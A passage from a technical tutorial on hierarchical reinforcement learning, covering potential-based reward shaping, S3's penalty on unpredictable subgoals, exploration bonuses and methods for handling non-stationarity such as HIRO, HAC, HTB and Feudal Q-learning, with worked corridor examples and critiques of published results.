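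An agent learned a similar habit in an early experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, described in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020). The agent was learning to ride a bicycle to a goal, but an added reward that seemed reasonable led it to ride in a loop and collect that reward repeatedly.

Giving each bonus only once prevents this kind of accumulation. However, *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time bonus can still change which path the agent prefers. If each step carries a penalty of 1, a single bonus of 3 for reaching a landmark makes a two-step detour to it worthwhile.

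### Pay for changes in potential

The standard solution comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, such as an estimate of how close it is to the goal. The extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is the discounted change in potential:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

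An upper-level decision lasts $c$ steps, so the potential has to shrink by $\gamma^c$, like the value of the next state in the upper level's update rule:

$$F_t = \gamma^{c}\,\Phi(s_{t+c}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

The discount in the extra reward must equal the one in the learner's update rule. If decisions vary in length, each decision's actual duration replaces $c$. If the upper level discounts once per decision, the extra reward uses that per-decision discount.

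Let $\Gamma$ be the discount for one decision and $s_k$ the state at decision $k$. Over an episode of $N$ decisions, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\Gamma^{k}\left[\Gamma\,\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\right] = \Gamma^{N}\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the last potential is 0, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the agent did. The extra reward therefore can't make one policy better than another. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, no other bonus that depends only on transitions is guaranteed to preserve the best policy, apart from trivial changes such as rescaling the whole reward.

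To repair the corridor bonus, the designer can set $\Phi(s) = -(12-s)/4$, which is −3 in cell 0, −2 in cell 4, −1 in cell 8 and 0 in cell 12. Without discounting, each four-cell walk toward the goal still earns +1, while waiting earns 0 and walking back four cells earns −1. With $\gamma = 0.99$ per step, the three plans have these values at the start:

| Plan | Task reward only | +1 per subgoal reached | Change in potential |
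|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to cell 12 | 17.9 | 20.7 | 20.9 |
| Wait for 22 decisions, then go | 7.4 | 23.0 | 10.4 |
| Never leave cell 0 | 0 | 15.6 | 3.0 |

The potential adds exactly 3 to every plan. Even waiting in cell 0 earns a small positive shaping reward each interval, because $0.99^4 \times (-3) + 3 \approx 0.12$. A loop can earn shaping reward, but it also delays the agent's later shaping rewards, so the discounted total stays the same. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against the common claim that a loop earns no shaping reward.

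The extra reward can still change the best policy if the potential is not 0 when an episode ends. Suppose that cell 4 contained a prize of 21 that ended the episode. Without discounting, the agent should take it, since walking on earns only 20. But if the designer leaves the final potential at −2, taking the prize earns 21 + 1 = 22 and walking on earns 20 + 3 = 23, so the agent skips the prize. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes Grześ's fix, which sets the potential to 0 wherever an episode ends. The totals are then 24 and 23, so taking the prize is best again. The same correction applies when the agent runs out of time, which is why the agent that never leaves cell 0 still gets 3 in the table.

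Wiewiora proved that an agent with a fixed potential $\Phi$ behaves exactly like an agent that has no potential but starts with $\Phi$ as its value estimates. A good potential therefore speeds up training by providing a good first guess at the values, while a bad one slows training without changing the best policy.

The two-door room shows how potential-based shaping differs from MAXQ's pseudo-rewards. Suppose the potential is minus the true remaining distance, so it is −9 at the start, −10 at the near door and −4 at the far door. Choosing the near door then earns −3 − 10 + 9 = −4, and choosing the far door earns −5 − 4 + 9 = 0, so the upper level can rank them after one decision. If the designer swapped the two door values by mistake, the near door would earn +2 at first and the far door −6. The rest of the trip would then add −6 and +6, so the totals would still be −4 and 0, whereas a wrong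 pseudo-reward permanently sends the lower level through the wrong door.

### Potentials that depend on more than the state

A potential based on distance works badly when the agent has to move away from the goal first, for example to fetch a key. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) therefore lets the potential depend on the history of visited states. A designer could set the potential to the number of listed subgoals the agent has achieved, which doesn't fall when the agent walks back with the key. The sum of the extra rewards cancels as before.

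The cancellation works in one-step learning methods such as Q-learning only if the agent's state includes everything the potential depends on. If the agent can't observe whether it has the key, it learns a single value for each cell that averages over both cases, so the value includes the wrong amount of future shaping reward for each.

The potential can also depend on the chosen subgoal, which is useful when the designer knows something about the choice itself. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended the theory to potentials of states and actions. For an upper level, the learned values become

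$$Q'(s,g) = Q(s,g) - \Phi(s,g)$$

The subtracted potential $\Phi(s,g)$ now varies between subgoals, so the subgoal with the highest $Q'(s,g)$ may not be the best. The upper level has to add the potential back by choosing the subgoal that maximises $Q'(s,g) + \Phi(s,g)$.

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that potentials can change during training without changing the best policy, as long as the agent uses each state's potential as it stood at the time of the visit. The same number is then added when the agent enters a state and subtracted when it leaves. The potentials don't have to converge, and the experiments included random ones that never did.

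Combining the last two ideas is harder. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed learning a potential over states and actions from arbitrary advice while the agent trains. They argued that if this potential started at zero, the agent could ignore the correction when choosing actions. Behboudian and colleagues found an error in the proof and showed that misleading advice can leave the agent with a worse policy. They corrected the method, but then even good advice no longer sped up learning. They instead proposed biasing the agent toward the advice at the start of training and gradually reducing the bias to zero.

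### S3: a penalty for unpredictable subgoals

Srivastava and Jerath apply potential-based shaping to the upper level in S3 (Stable Subgoal Selection). They argue that an upper level should prefer subgoals whose results it can predict. For example, planning is easier from a hallway junction that the lower level reaches reliably than from a nearby narrow doorway where it might get stuck.

S3 trains a network to predict where the agent will be at the end of a decision interval. The training examples are records of the starting state, the subgoal and the landing state $c$ steps later. The prediction is a mixture of $K$ bell curves:

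$$\hat p(s_{t+c}\mid s_t,g_t) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k\,\mathcal{N}(\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$$

Each curve stands for one possible outcome, with probability $\alpha_k$, centre $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$. If a pushed block may either slide into place or jam, the mixture can represent both outcomes, whereas a single curve would be centred somewhere between them.

The spread $u(s,g)$ is the sum of the variances of all coordinates under this mixture, so it includes both the variation within each outcome and the distance between outcomes. Suppose the corridor agent is in cell 0 with cell 4 as its subgoal, and it lands in cell 4 with probability 0.8 and in cell 2 with probability 0.2. The average landing point is 3.6 and the spread is $0.8 \times 0.4^2 + 0.2 \times 1.6^2 = 0.64$. S3's potential is $\Phi = -\beta u$, where $\beta$ is a weight.

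A low spread doesn't mean that the lower level reaches the subgoal. The spread is 0 if the lower level always ends in cell 4 when the upper level names cell 12. It is also 0 if the agent reliably stays where it is. Srivastava and Jerath mention the average squared distance from the landing point to the subgoal as an alternative measure, which would detect the first case but not the second.

They added the penalty to HRAC, which already favours nearby subgoals, and compared the result with HRAC alone and with HIRO. After five million steps, the average success rates over five runs, with standard errors, were:

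| Task | S3 | HIRO | HRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Fall | 0.374 ± 0.054 | 0.059 ± 0.059 | 0.000 ± 0.000 |
| Ant Push | 0.186 ± 0.107 | 0.134 ± 0.101 | 0.180 ± 0.180 |
| Ant Maze | 0.827 ± 0.024 | 0.790 ± 0.067 | 0.832 ± 0.039 |

The penalty clearly helped on Ant Fall, where a badly placed block makes success impossible and small differences in the ant's approach lead to very different results. It made no visible difference in Ant Maze, where walking is fairly predictable.

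Five runs are few for tasks this erratic. HRAC's average of 0.180 on Ant Push equals its standard error, which means that one run had a success rate of about 90% and the other four never succeeded. HRAC's score on Ant Fall is also surprisingly low. In the comparison of learned goal spaces, Wang and colleagues measured 45% for HRAC on a task of the same name after the same number of steps, which is higher than S3's result here. The set-ups may differ, but the advantage over HRAC needs to be tested again with more runs.

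The subgoals changed as Srivastava and Jerath intended. On Ant Fall, HRAC's subgoals were scattered, while S3's were concentrated around the crossing. On Ant Push, pushing the block from the south makes the goal permanently unreachable. Many of the predicted landing points lay in that dangerous area early in training, but by the end they formed a tight cluster outside it. The ant also kept moving toward its subgoals, so the penalty did not simply teach it to stand still.

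### Whether the penalty leaves the best policy unchanged

The theory of subgoal-dependent potentials gives reasons to doubt Srivastava and Jerath's claim that their penalty leaves the best upper-level policy unchanged. If the claim is correct, the cautious subgoals would result from faster learning, and an upper level without the penalty would eventually choose them too.

Let $u_k$ be the spread predicted for decision $k$. The paper's equation and its algorithm add different rewards to that decision:

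$$\text{equation:}\quad -\gamma\beta u_{k+1} + \beta u_k \qquad\qquad \text{algorithm:}\quad -\beta u_k + \beta u_{k-1}$$

Under the equation, a subgoal's learned value is its task value plus $\beta u$, so unpredictable subgoals look better than they are. To correct this, the upper level would have to subtract $\beta u$ when choosing a subgoal, but the algorithm has no such step.

The algorithm instead subtracts a penalty for each subgoal's spread immediately and adds it back at the next decision. It leaves out the discount factor, so if the upper level discounts by 0.99 per decision, 1% of each penalty remains. It never adds back the penalty for an episode's last decision, because it doesn't set the final potential to 0.

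A larger problem is that the upper level observes the current state but not the previous subgoal, so it can't tell how large the next refund will be. Suppose that a bold subgoal has a task value of 10 and a spread of 3, while a cautious one has a task value of 9 and a spread of 1. Let $\beta = 1$, without discounting. With exact refunds, the bold subgoal is worth 10 − 3 + 3 = 10 and the cautious one 9 − 1 + 1 = 9. Now suppose that both lead to the same places and appear equally often in memory. The upper level then learns an average refund of 2 for those places, whichever subgoal came before:

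$$\text{bold: } 10 - 3 + 2 = 9, \qquad \text{cautious: } 9 - 1 + 2 = 10$$

It will choose the cautious subgoal, which earns less task reward. Adding the previous spread to the upper level's state would allow exact refunds.

The prediction model is still learning, but this matters less. Within one episode, the algorithm adds back the same amount it subtracted, as Devlin and Kudenko's condition requires. But the upper level trains on random samples from memory, which mix amounts computed by older and newer versions of the model. The resulting error should shrink as the model settles.

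Srivastava and Jerath also keep $\beta$ small so that the penalty doesn't outweigh the task reward. A true potential could be any size without changing the best policy, although a very large one might slow learning. Their experiments therefore can't distinguish faster learning from a changed objective. A useful test would be to reduce $\beta$ to zero late in training. If the upper level kept its cautious subgoals and its success rate, the task reward alone would be enough to sustain them.

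Even changing the objective may be harmless on Ant Fall, because one badly placed block ruins the episode, so the task reward already favours reliable subgoals. The risk is greater in tasks where the best route is somewhat unpredictable but mistakes do little harm.

### Reward novelty, uncertainty or learning progress

An upper level that avoids unpredictable results may never try an unfamiliar door. Exploration rewards counter this. A novelty reward encourages the agent to visit states it has rarely seen, and an uncertainty reward encourages it to go where its predictions are poor. Both are useful when the agent has not yet found the task reward, since it would otherwise have to find it by chance.

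Whether uncertainty should earn a reward or a penalty depends on its cause. Visiting a place more will improve the predictions if the agent has little experience of it, but not if the result is random. Srivastava and Jerath contrast S3 with a method that rewards the upper level for entering regions where it has little experience. S3's measure of spread can't fully separate the two causes, because a lower level that is still learning produces scattered landing points even where the environment is predictable.

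The same confusion can trap a novelty-seeking agent. In the "noisy TV" problem, an agent stays near a source of randomness because the source always produces something new. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in Montezuma's Revenge called "dancing with skulls", in which the agent seeks out danger.

*Learning progress* avoids both traps by measuring how quickly performance is improving. The table compares three extra rewards for four possible subgoals. Novelty is one divided by the square root of the number of attempts, a common choice, and the spread counts a success as 1 and a miss as 0:

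| Subgoal | Attempts | Success rate, earlier → now | Spread (penalised) | Novelty (rewarded) | Progress (rewarded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in place | 10,000 | 100% → 100% | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Far door, still learning | 100 | 40% → 60% | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Gate that opens at random | 2,500 | 50% → 50% | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Locked door | 400 | 0% → 0% | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

The penalty on spread is almost as large for the far door as for the random gate, although practice will make only the far door reliable. Novelty is highest for the far door, but second highest for the locked one. Learning progress rewards only the far door, so it suits an agent with many possible subgoals of different difficulty. But it doesn't depend on the task, so an agent may spend its time improving at something useless. It also stays at zero until the first success, so it gives the agent no reason to keep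 trying a difficult subgoal before then.

People seem to judge their progress by more than their success rate. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a combination lock. Every failed attempt rules out one combination, so a person gets closer to opening the lock even though their success rate remains zero. Molinaro and colleagues call this *latent learning progress*.

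To study it, they had 175 people play an online game in which they chose which of six potions to brew and then guessed the right sequence of ingredients. After 12 practice trials with assigned potions, each participant made 144 free choices. The game showed only whether the potion had worked and paid nothing for success. Until the first success with a potion, the researchers measured how much of the search remained:

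$$\text{LLP} = 1 - \frac{\text{sequences tried}}{\text{possible sequences}}$$

A two-ingredient potion had 12 possible sequences, so a participant who had tried nine without success had an LLP of 0.25, while ordinary learning progress would still be zero. After the first success, LLP dropped to 0. A preference for low LLP means a person likes to finish goals that are nearly solved.

The researchers then fitted several models of how people chose. All included past success with each potion, and some added ordinary learning progress, latent progress or a preference for potions with related recipes. Latent progress explained the choices better than ordinary progress did, though people's strategies varied considerably.

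Some recipes combined simpler ones, much as an upper-level plan combines subtasks. Participants needed about 17 attempts to find a four-ingredient recipe built from two simpler potions, compared with 22 for an unrelated recipe of the same length. Recognising such a connection can greatly reduce the remaining search before performance improves.

The measure suited the game because each potion had one correct sequence and the feedback was always accurate, so a failed attempt ruled out one sequence. A robot that fails to reach a doorway can't rule out a movement from a short list in the same way. An upper level would need another way to estimate how much the lower level had learned from a failure, and Molinaro and colleagues knew of no artificial agent that chose its goals by latent progress.

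### Keep exploration rewards from taking over

Exploration rewards usually depend on the agent's whole history, so they don't fit the simple formula for a potential. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) converts them into a form that leaves the best policy unchanged. The basic version gives the agent its bonuses during the episode and subtracts them all on the last step.

Forbes and colleagues tested this method on Montezuma's Revenge with a flat agent and a novelty reward, and the agent never scored a point. The final penalty that cancels the bonuses has to make up for all the discounting since they arrived. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an episode of 1,000 steps, cancelling bonuses worth 1 at the start requires a final penalty of about 23,000. An upper level that discounted once per ten-step decision would need a penalty of only 2.7. Subtracting each bonus one step later avoided the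 huge penalty, but that agent still scored significantly less than one with the plain novelty reward.

Fading the bonus out, as Zhang and colleagues do, also preserves the best policy. In Montezuma's Revenge, Forbes and colleagues reduced the novelty bonus to zero by the middle of training. Scores were good early on but fell sharply as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. An agent that still depends on the bonus to reach the task reward can stop reaching it once the bonus is gone.

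ADOPS keeps the bonus but limits its influence. The agent estimates future task reward and future bonuses separately. The method caps the bonus for choices that are worse for the task, so that they still look worse overall, and raises it where necessary for choices that are at least as good. Suppose two subgoals are worth 10 and 9 in task reward, the upper level currently chooses the first, and only the second earns a bonus, of 3. With the full bonus, the second would win by 12 to 10. ADOPS cuts the bonus to just under 1, so the first remains better.

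All versions of ADOPS scored higher than the earlier safe methods. A version that phased in the limits did best, and it was the only one that beat the plain novelty reward by a statistically significant margin. The phase-in helps because early estimates of task reward are poor, and a limit based on those estimates may remove a bonus the agent needs to explore.

An upper level would probably need an even slower phase-in. Its estimate for a subgoal also depends on the lower level's current skill, so the limit could remove the bonus for a subgoal that the lower level is about to master.

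## Train the upper level while the lower level is still changing

The value of a subgoal changes whenever the lower level changes, but replay memory doesn't show which version of the lower level produced a result. In an early episode in the corridor, the upper level names cell 4 from cell 0, and the unskilled lower level moves left, right, left and right. The first move runs into the wall, so the agent ends in cell 1. A few hundred episodes later, the same subgoal takes the agent to cell 4. The upper level's memory then contains both transitions:

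$$(\text{cell }0,\ \text{subgoal }4,\ \text{reward }0,\ \text{cell }1) \qquad (\text{cell }0,\ \text{subgoal }4,\ \text{reward }0,\ \text{cell }4)$$

The same state and subgoal lead to different results at different times in training, which is called *non-stationarity*. Q-learning averages the old and new results. Suppose that three quarters of the transitions for cell 4 are old, and that the agent has always reached cell 2 when given it as a subgoal. Suppose also that the upper level correctly values everything after the first decision. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the upper level's value for cell 4 settles at 17.51 and its value for cell 2 at 17.55. It therefore ranks cell 2 higher, although cell 4 is worth 17.91 with the present lower level. The upper level then sets cell 4 as the subgoal less often, so new transitions replace the old ones more slowly.

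The lower level's stored transitions stay accurate for longer than the upper level's. A move right from cell 2 leads to cell 3 whichever policy chose it, so an old single-step transition is still correct. The upper level's memory also covers a much longer history. Nachum and colleagues stored 200,000 transitions for each level. Because the upper level makes one decision every ten steps, its memory covers 2 million steps, while the lower level's covers 200,000.

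Levy and colleagues identify two reasons the same subgoal can lead to different results during training. The lower level's policy changes as it learns, and the lower level also adds random variation to its actions to explore. This exploration makes results vary even between updates, when the policy is fixed.

The simplest remedy is to train the lower level first and then freeze it. Nachum and colleagues tried this, training the lower level on random subgoals for 2 million steps. The frozen version beat their full method on Ant Gather, where a simulated ant collects apples and avoids bombs. It did worse than the full method on the harder navigation tasks, where the ant needs different skills at different stages and encounters some situations only after learning to reach them. An agent could instead discard old experience after each update, but it would then need far more steps in the environment.

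### Relabel with the subgoal that best explains the actions

HIRO, the method of Nachum and colleagues, keeps the old experience and changes the subgoal stored with it. For each stored interval, it looks for a subgoal that would make the *current* lower level take the recorded actions:

$$\tilde g = \arg\max_{g}\left[-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=t}^{t+c-1}\lVert a_i - \pi(s_i,g_i)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $a_i$ is the action recorded in state $s_i$, and $\pi(s_i,g_i)$ is the action that the current lower level would choose in that state without exploration noise. The subgoal $g_i$ is the candidate $g$ expressed relative to the agent's new position. If the noise is Gaussian, the expression in brackets is the log-probability of the recorded actions, up to constants.

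For the early episode in the corridor, let a move left count as −1 and a move right as +1. A trained lower level that is already at its subgoal has to move anyway, so assume that it steps left and comes back:

| Cell | Recorded move | Current move for subgoal 1 | Current move for subgoal 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left | Right | Right |
| 0 | Right | Right | Right |
| 1 | Left | Left | Right |
| 0 | Right | Right | Right |

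Each disagreement adds $2^2 = 4$ to the sum, so cell 1 scores −2 and cell 4 scores −4. HIRO therefore replaces cell 4 with cell 1 and stores the transition (cell 0, subgoal 1, reward 0, cell 1). The later transition keeps cell 4 as its subgoal, because the current lower level would still make the same four moves when given that subgoal. The two transitions now have different subgoals, so they no longer produce the misleading average.

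The match is imperfect, however, because no subgoal would make the trained lower level push against the wall and then walk to cell 1. The relabelled transition therefore still describes behaviour that will not recur. HIRO also can't search every possible subgoal for a robot, so it compares ten candidates: the original subgoal, the change of state that occurred, and eight random subgoals drawn around that change. The random subgoals have a standard deviation of a quarter of the permitted range, which is 5 units for the ant's horizontal position, where the range is −10 to 10.

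Relabelling mattered most on tasks where mistakes did the most harm. Nachum and colleagues took the best policy from each of ten training runs of 10 million steps, and these policies succeeded on average 99% of the time on Ant Maze, 92% on Ant Push and 66% on Ant Fall. A version that ignored non-stationarity did quite well on the easier tasks but fell clearly behind on Ant Push and Ant Fall. Another version also gave the lower level copies of its transitions with random subgoals. This version learned faster at first and then levelled off, perhaps because the lower level had to master almost any subgoal instead of just those the upper level set.

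They also tried the textbook correction for data from an old policy, which multiplies each result by an importance weight:

$$w_t = \prod_{i=t}^{t+c-1}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i,g_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i\mid s_i,g_i)}$$

This keeps the original subgoal and is correct on average, but the weights vary enormously. If the old policy chose left or right with equal probability and the new one moves right 90% of the time, ten recorded moves to the right get a weight of $1.8^{10} \approx 357$, while ten to the left get about one ten-millionth. A few transitions then dominate learning, and the method did not work well in practice.

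Another weakness of HIRO's formula is that it compares actions in the states the old policy visited, although a policy that chose a different first action would have reached different states. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* tries to correct this by using a learned model of the environment to simulate where the current lower level would go, and comparing the resulting actions with the recorded ones.

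### Store the state that the agent reached

Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), the method of Levy and colleagues, makes the simpler substitution already described, with the state reached in place of the subgoal. The early attempt to reach cell 4 becomes

$$[\,\text{state}=0,\ \text{subgoal}=1,\ \text{reward}=-1,\ \text{next state}=1,\ \text{goal}=12,\ \text{discount}=\gamma\,]$$

Levy and colleagues call this a *hindsight action transition*. Because it assumes a perfect lower level, later improvements don't make it obsolete.

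HAC and HIRO choose the same subgoal in this example, but they can differ. Suppose the lower level is still so poorly trained that it ends in cell 1 whenever the upper level sets cell 3 as the subgoal. If an old transition contains the same moves that the lower level makes now when given cell 3, HIRO can relabel the transition with cell 3, so its upper level learns to work with the current lower level. HAC stores cell 1 instead, because a fully trained lower level would reach cell 1 when given that subgoal. Its upper level therefore learns to plan for a fully trained lower level.

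*Guided Cooperation* argues that HAC's relabelled subgoals fit an earlier version of the lower level and so make non-stationarity worse. This criticism is fair if the upper level should choose subgoals that suit the current lower level. Levy and colleagues had a different aim, and they added subgoal testing to discourage subgoals that the lower level can't yet reach.

The drawback of this substitution is that the reward depends only on the number of subgoals, not on the path taken. The upper level earns −1 for each subgoal except the one that completes the task, so, as in the two-door room, it can't distinguish routes that need the same number of subgoals. If the lower level has up to $H = 5$ steps per subgoal, a 6-step route and a 10-step route both take two subgoals and earn −1, while an 11-step route takes three and earns −2. In the robot experiments, two-level agents generally had an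 $H$ between 20 and 30. At $H = 30$, routes of 31 and 60 steps earn the same reward.

Rewards collected along the way are a bigger problem. *Hierarchical Time-Aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) gives the example of two lower-level policies that reach the same place, one collecting a reward of 1 and the other 10. Storing that place as the subgoal doesn't make the two results interchangeable. HAC's reward suits a task like "get to the exit", but on Ant Gather it would leave out every apple and bomb collected between the start and end of an interval.

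Chance events cause a further error, even with a perfect lower level. For example, the earlier gate opens at random and lets the agent through within four steps 59% of the time. HAC stores each success under "far side" and each failure under "near side", so the far side appears to be reachable every time. If HAC tests 30% of decisions, about 12 of the 41 failures in 100 attempts are recorded as failures to reach the far side, giving an apparent success rate of $59/(59+12) \approx 83\%$. HIRO should avoid most of this error, because the lower level takes the same actions whether or not the gate opens, and the original subgoal best explains those actions in both cases.

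HAC also changes the *final* goal in copies of its transitions. If the agent moves from cell 0 to cells 1, 3 and then 5 without reaching cell 12, HAC can store the three decisions again with cell 5 as the final goal. The third decision then earns a reward of 0 instead of −1. Every episode thus contains an example of reaching some goal, from which a network can generalise to others. The lower level gets similar copies of its own transitions.

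Levy and colleagues tested agents with one, two and three levels on grid worlds and four simulated robot tasks, including a robot arm and an ant in four connected rooms. Three levels did better than two, and two did better than one, on every task. The single-level agents also trained on copies of their experience with changed goals, so that technique alone doesn't explain the advantage of hierarchy. Results were averaged over 50 runs in the grid worlds and at least seven in the robot tasks. The three-level agents were the first to learn three levels at the same time in tasks with continuous states and actions.

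A two-level HAC agent also clearly beat HIRO on all three robot tasks where Levy and colleagues compared them. They suggest that HIRO's upper level may have to wait for the lower level to settle before it can learn a useful policy. But HIRO did not use copies of transitions with changed goals, which help greatly when rewards are rare. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for HAC as a whole than for its treatment of non-stationarity.

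### Value the original subgoal under the current lower level

Both substitutions leave the upper level without direct information about the subgoal it originally chose. After HIRO changes cell 4 to cell 1 in the early transition, that transition provides information about cell 1 but no direct information about cell 4. The upper level still needs a current estimate of cell 4's value to decide whether to choose it again. Liu and Jing examined 16 agents trained with relabelling and found that only 27.9% of the relabelled training examples kept the original subgoal.

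Their method, Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping (HTB), relies on recorded single steps staying valid when the lower level changes. It combines these steps with the actions that the current lower level would choose, rather than using the state where a whole recorded interval ended.

Let $n$ be the number of steps left before the upper level chooses again. $V_n(s,g)$ is the expected task reward from pursuing subgoal $g$ for those $n$ steps and then continuing with both current policies. $Q_n(s,g,a)$ is the same quantity when the first action is $a$. Leaving out the final goal of the task, which stays fixed during an episode, the equations are

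$$Q_n(s,g,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + (1-d)\,C_n(s',g')\mid s,a\,\right], \qquad V_n(s,g) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s,g)}\left[Q_n(s,g,a)\right]$$

$$C_n(s',g') = \begin{cases} V_{n-1}(s',g') & \text{if } n>1\\ \gamma\,V_c(s',\mu(s')) & \text{if } n=1 \end{cases}$$

The value of a step is its reward $r$ plus the value $C_n$ of what follows, or just $r$ if the episode ends ($d=1$). While steps remain in the current interval, the agent continues with the same subgoal, restated as $g'$ from its new position. When none remain, the upper-level policy $\mu$ picks the next subgoal and a new interval of $c$ steps begins. HTB discounts only when $\mu$ picks a new subgoal.

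In the corridor, suppose the current lower level always moves right when its subgoal is cell 4. The upper level's value for subgoal 8 at cell 4 is already 19.8, since the final reward of 20 comes one decision later. From cell 3 with one step left, the value of subgoal 4 is $0.99 \times 19.8 \approx 19.6$. The same value passes back to cell 2 with two steps left, cell 1 with three and cell 0 with four. This calculation requires a recorded move right from each of those cells, but the agent could have had any subgoal at the time.

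The early episode does no harm here. In it, a move left from cell 0 hits the wall, and a move left from cell 1 leads back to cell 0. These moves would still have the same results, but they don't affect the value of subgoal 4 because the current lower level no longer makes them. The episode's moves right from cell 0 are still useful.

The value estimate must account for the remaining time because the same state and subgoal can have different values at different times. Liu and Jing give a minimal example with one state and two actions, which pay 1 and 0. One subgoal makes the lower level choose the action that pays 1, but the upper level will switch to the other subgoal at its next decision. The first subgoal is worth 1 if one step remains before that decision and 2 if two remain. An estimate that ignores the remaining time must be wrong by at least 0.5 in at least one of these cases.

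They prove that a stored step gives the right target on average, whichever policy produced it. The proof assumes that the state contains everything needed to predict the next one and that the choice of subgoal to evaluate doesn't depend on how the step turned out. Evaluating the current lower level also requires examples of the actions it would choose. If the agent had never moved right from cell 3, the memory would contain no data for calculating the last step, and a neural network would have to extrapolate from other steps.

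Errors also accumulate when many estimates are chained. HTB therefore gives the single-step calculation only 5% of the weight in training and gives the other 95% to a second target, which adds up the rewards actually recorded until the next decision. These rewards came from an old lower level, so the second target still uses HIRO's relabelling, but with only the actions from the current step onward.

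Liu and Jing trained five runs of each method for 10 million steps, with matching random seeds, and measured success at the last step of an episode. In the table, "recorded rewards only" means the same remaining-time method with all the weight on the second target:

| Method | Relabelling | Ant Fall | Ant Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIRO | Yes | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Recorded rewards only | Yes | 13.6% | 13.2% |
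| HTB | Yes | 32.8% | 14.0% |
| Recorded rewards only | No | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| HTB | No | 24.4% | 0.8% |

On Ant Fall, HTB outperformed HIRO by 23.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8.8 to 39.2. Most of that improvement came from the single-step calculation, despite its small weight. On Ant Push, the interval ran from 0.0 to 32.4 points, so there may have been no improvement, and the single-step calculation added less than one point.

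The HIRO scores are far below the 66% on Ant Fall and 92% on Ant Push that Nachum and colleagues published for tasks of the same names. Liu and Jing used their own implementation and measured the final policy, while the published scores are for the best policy found during training. The difference in measurement may explain part of the gap, but probably not all. HTB's 32.8% is therefore evidence of an improvement within one code base, but doesn't establish that HTB beats HIRO at its best. The agents also couldn't observe the movable block in either task, so the state didn't contain everything the proof requires.

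Relabelling did not always help. Liu and Jing tested 64 combinations of task, method and weight on a set of simpler reaching tasks, each with and without relabelling. In 60 of them, the average success rate was higher without it. In one task with sparse reward, turning relabelling off raised HTB's success rate from 32% to 96%. An agent that used only recorded rewards, also without relabelling, reached 95%, so the single-step calculation was not the reason for HTB's high score. In two mazes with sparse reward, HTB did worse than that simpler agent, with 19% against 35% in one and 10% against 15% in the other. A designer should therefore test relabelling on their own task before relying on it.

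Better value estimates don't guarantee better decisions either. HTB estimates an action's value as a shared value for the subgoal minus a correction for the action, so experience with one action also changes the estimates for the others. With both policies frozen, Liu and Jing trained such a network on two actions in each situation and tested it on a third. Its average error was 19.3 on one task and 1.1 on another, compared with 50.5 and 8.5 for a network without the shared value. But the subgoals its estimates would select were not consistently better across tasks.

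### Let the upper level learn more slowly

Another approach is to separate the speeds at which the two levels learn. If the upper level changes slowly enough, the lower level has time to adapt to it, and the upper level then learns from a lower level that is nearly finished. Manenti and Iannelli turn this idea into a theorem about *Feudal Q-learning*, in which both levels use the Q-learning rules given for the corridor. After $m$ updates, the learning rate, or step size, is $\beta_m$ for the upper level's values $Q^{\text{up}}$ and $\alpha_m$ for the lower level's values $Q^{\text{low}}$. The lower level's input also includes the number of steps since the last decision, which serves the same purpose as HTB's remaining time. The step sizes have to satisfy

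$$\sum_m\alpha_m=\sum_m\beta_m=\infty, \qquad \sum_m(\alpha_m^2+\beta_m^2)<\infty, \qquad \frac{\beta_m}{\alpha_m}\to 0$$

The first condition lets learning continue for as long as necessary, and the second makes random errors average out. The third makes the upper level learn more and more slowly relative to the lower level. In the experiments, the step sizes began at about 0.49 for the lower level and 0.025 for the upper level, and the ratio between them then grew.

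The other assumptions restrict the setting:

- Rewards are bounded, and there are finitely many states, actions and subgoals.
- Both levels learn from data that their current policies produce.
- Each policy changes smoothly with its values. Choosing subgoals with probabilities that rise with their values is acceptable, but always taking the best one except for occasional random choices is not, because the policy jumps when two values cross.
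- Both levels keep trying every option but choose the best one with a probability that approaches 1.
- A technical condition governs how the policies behave when all values become very large.

By the theorem, these assumptions ensure that both sets of values stay bounded and converge with probability 1 to a pair in which each level is optimal given the other. The theorem doesn't apply to HIRO, HAC or HTB, which all learn from old data. Nachum and colleagues updated HIRO's upper level only once for every ten updates of the lower level, but that ratio stayed constant instead of approaching zero.

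Manenti and Iannelli tested convergence in their grid world over 5,000 episodes of 300 steps each. After about 886 episodes, the agent consistently earned a total reward of 49, which ordinary Q-learning also eventually reached. Raising the upper level's step size sped up learning up to a point, but when the step size was too large, the agent failed to find the best policy. These results, averaged over five runs in one small environment, fit the theorem's explanation of why the upper level should learn more slowly than the lower level. They also show that a step size smaller than necessary slows training.

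### Best replies and best commitments

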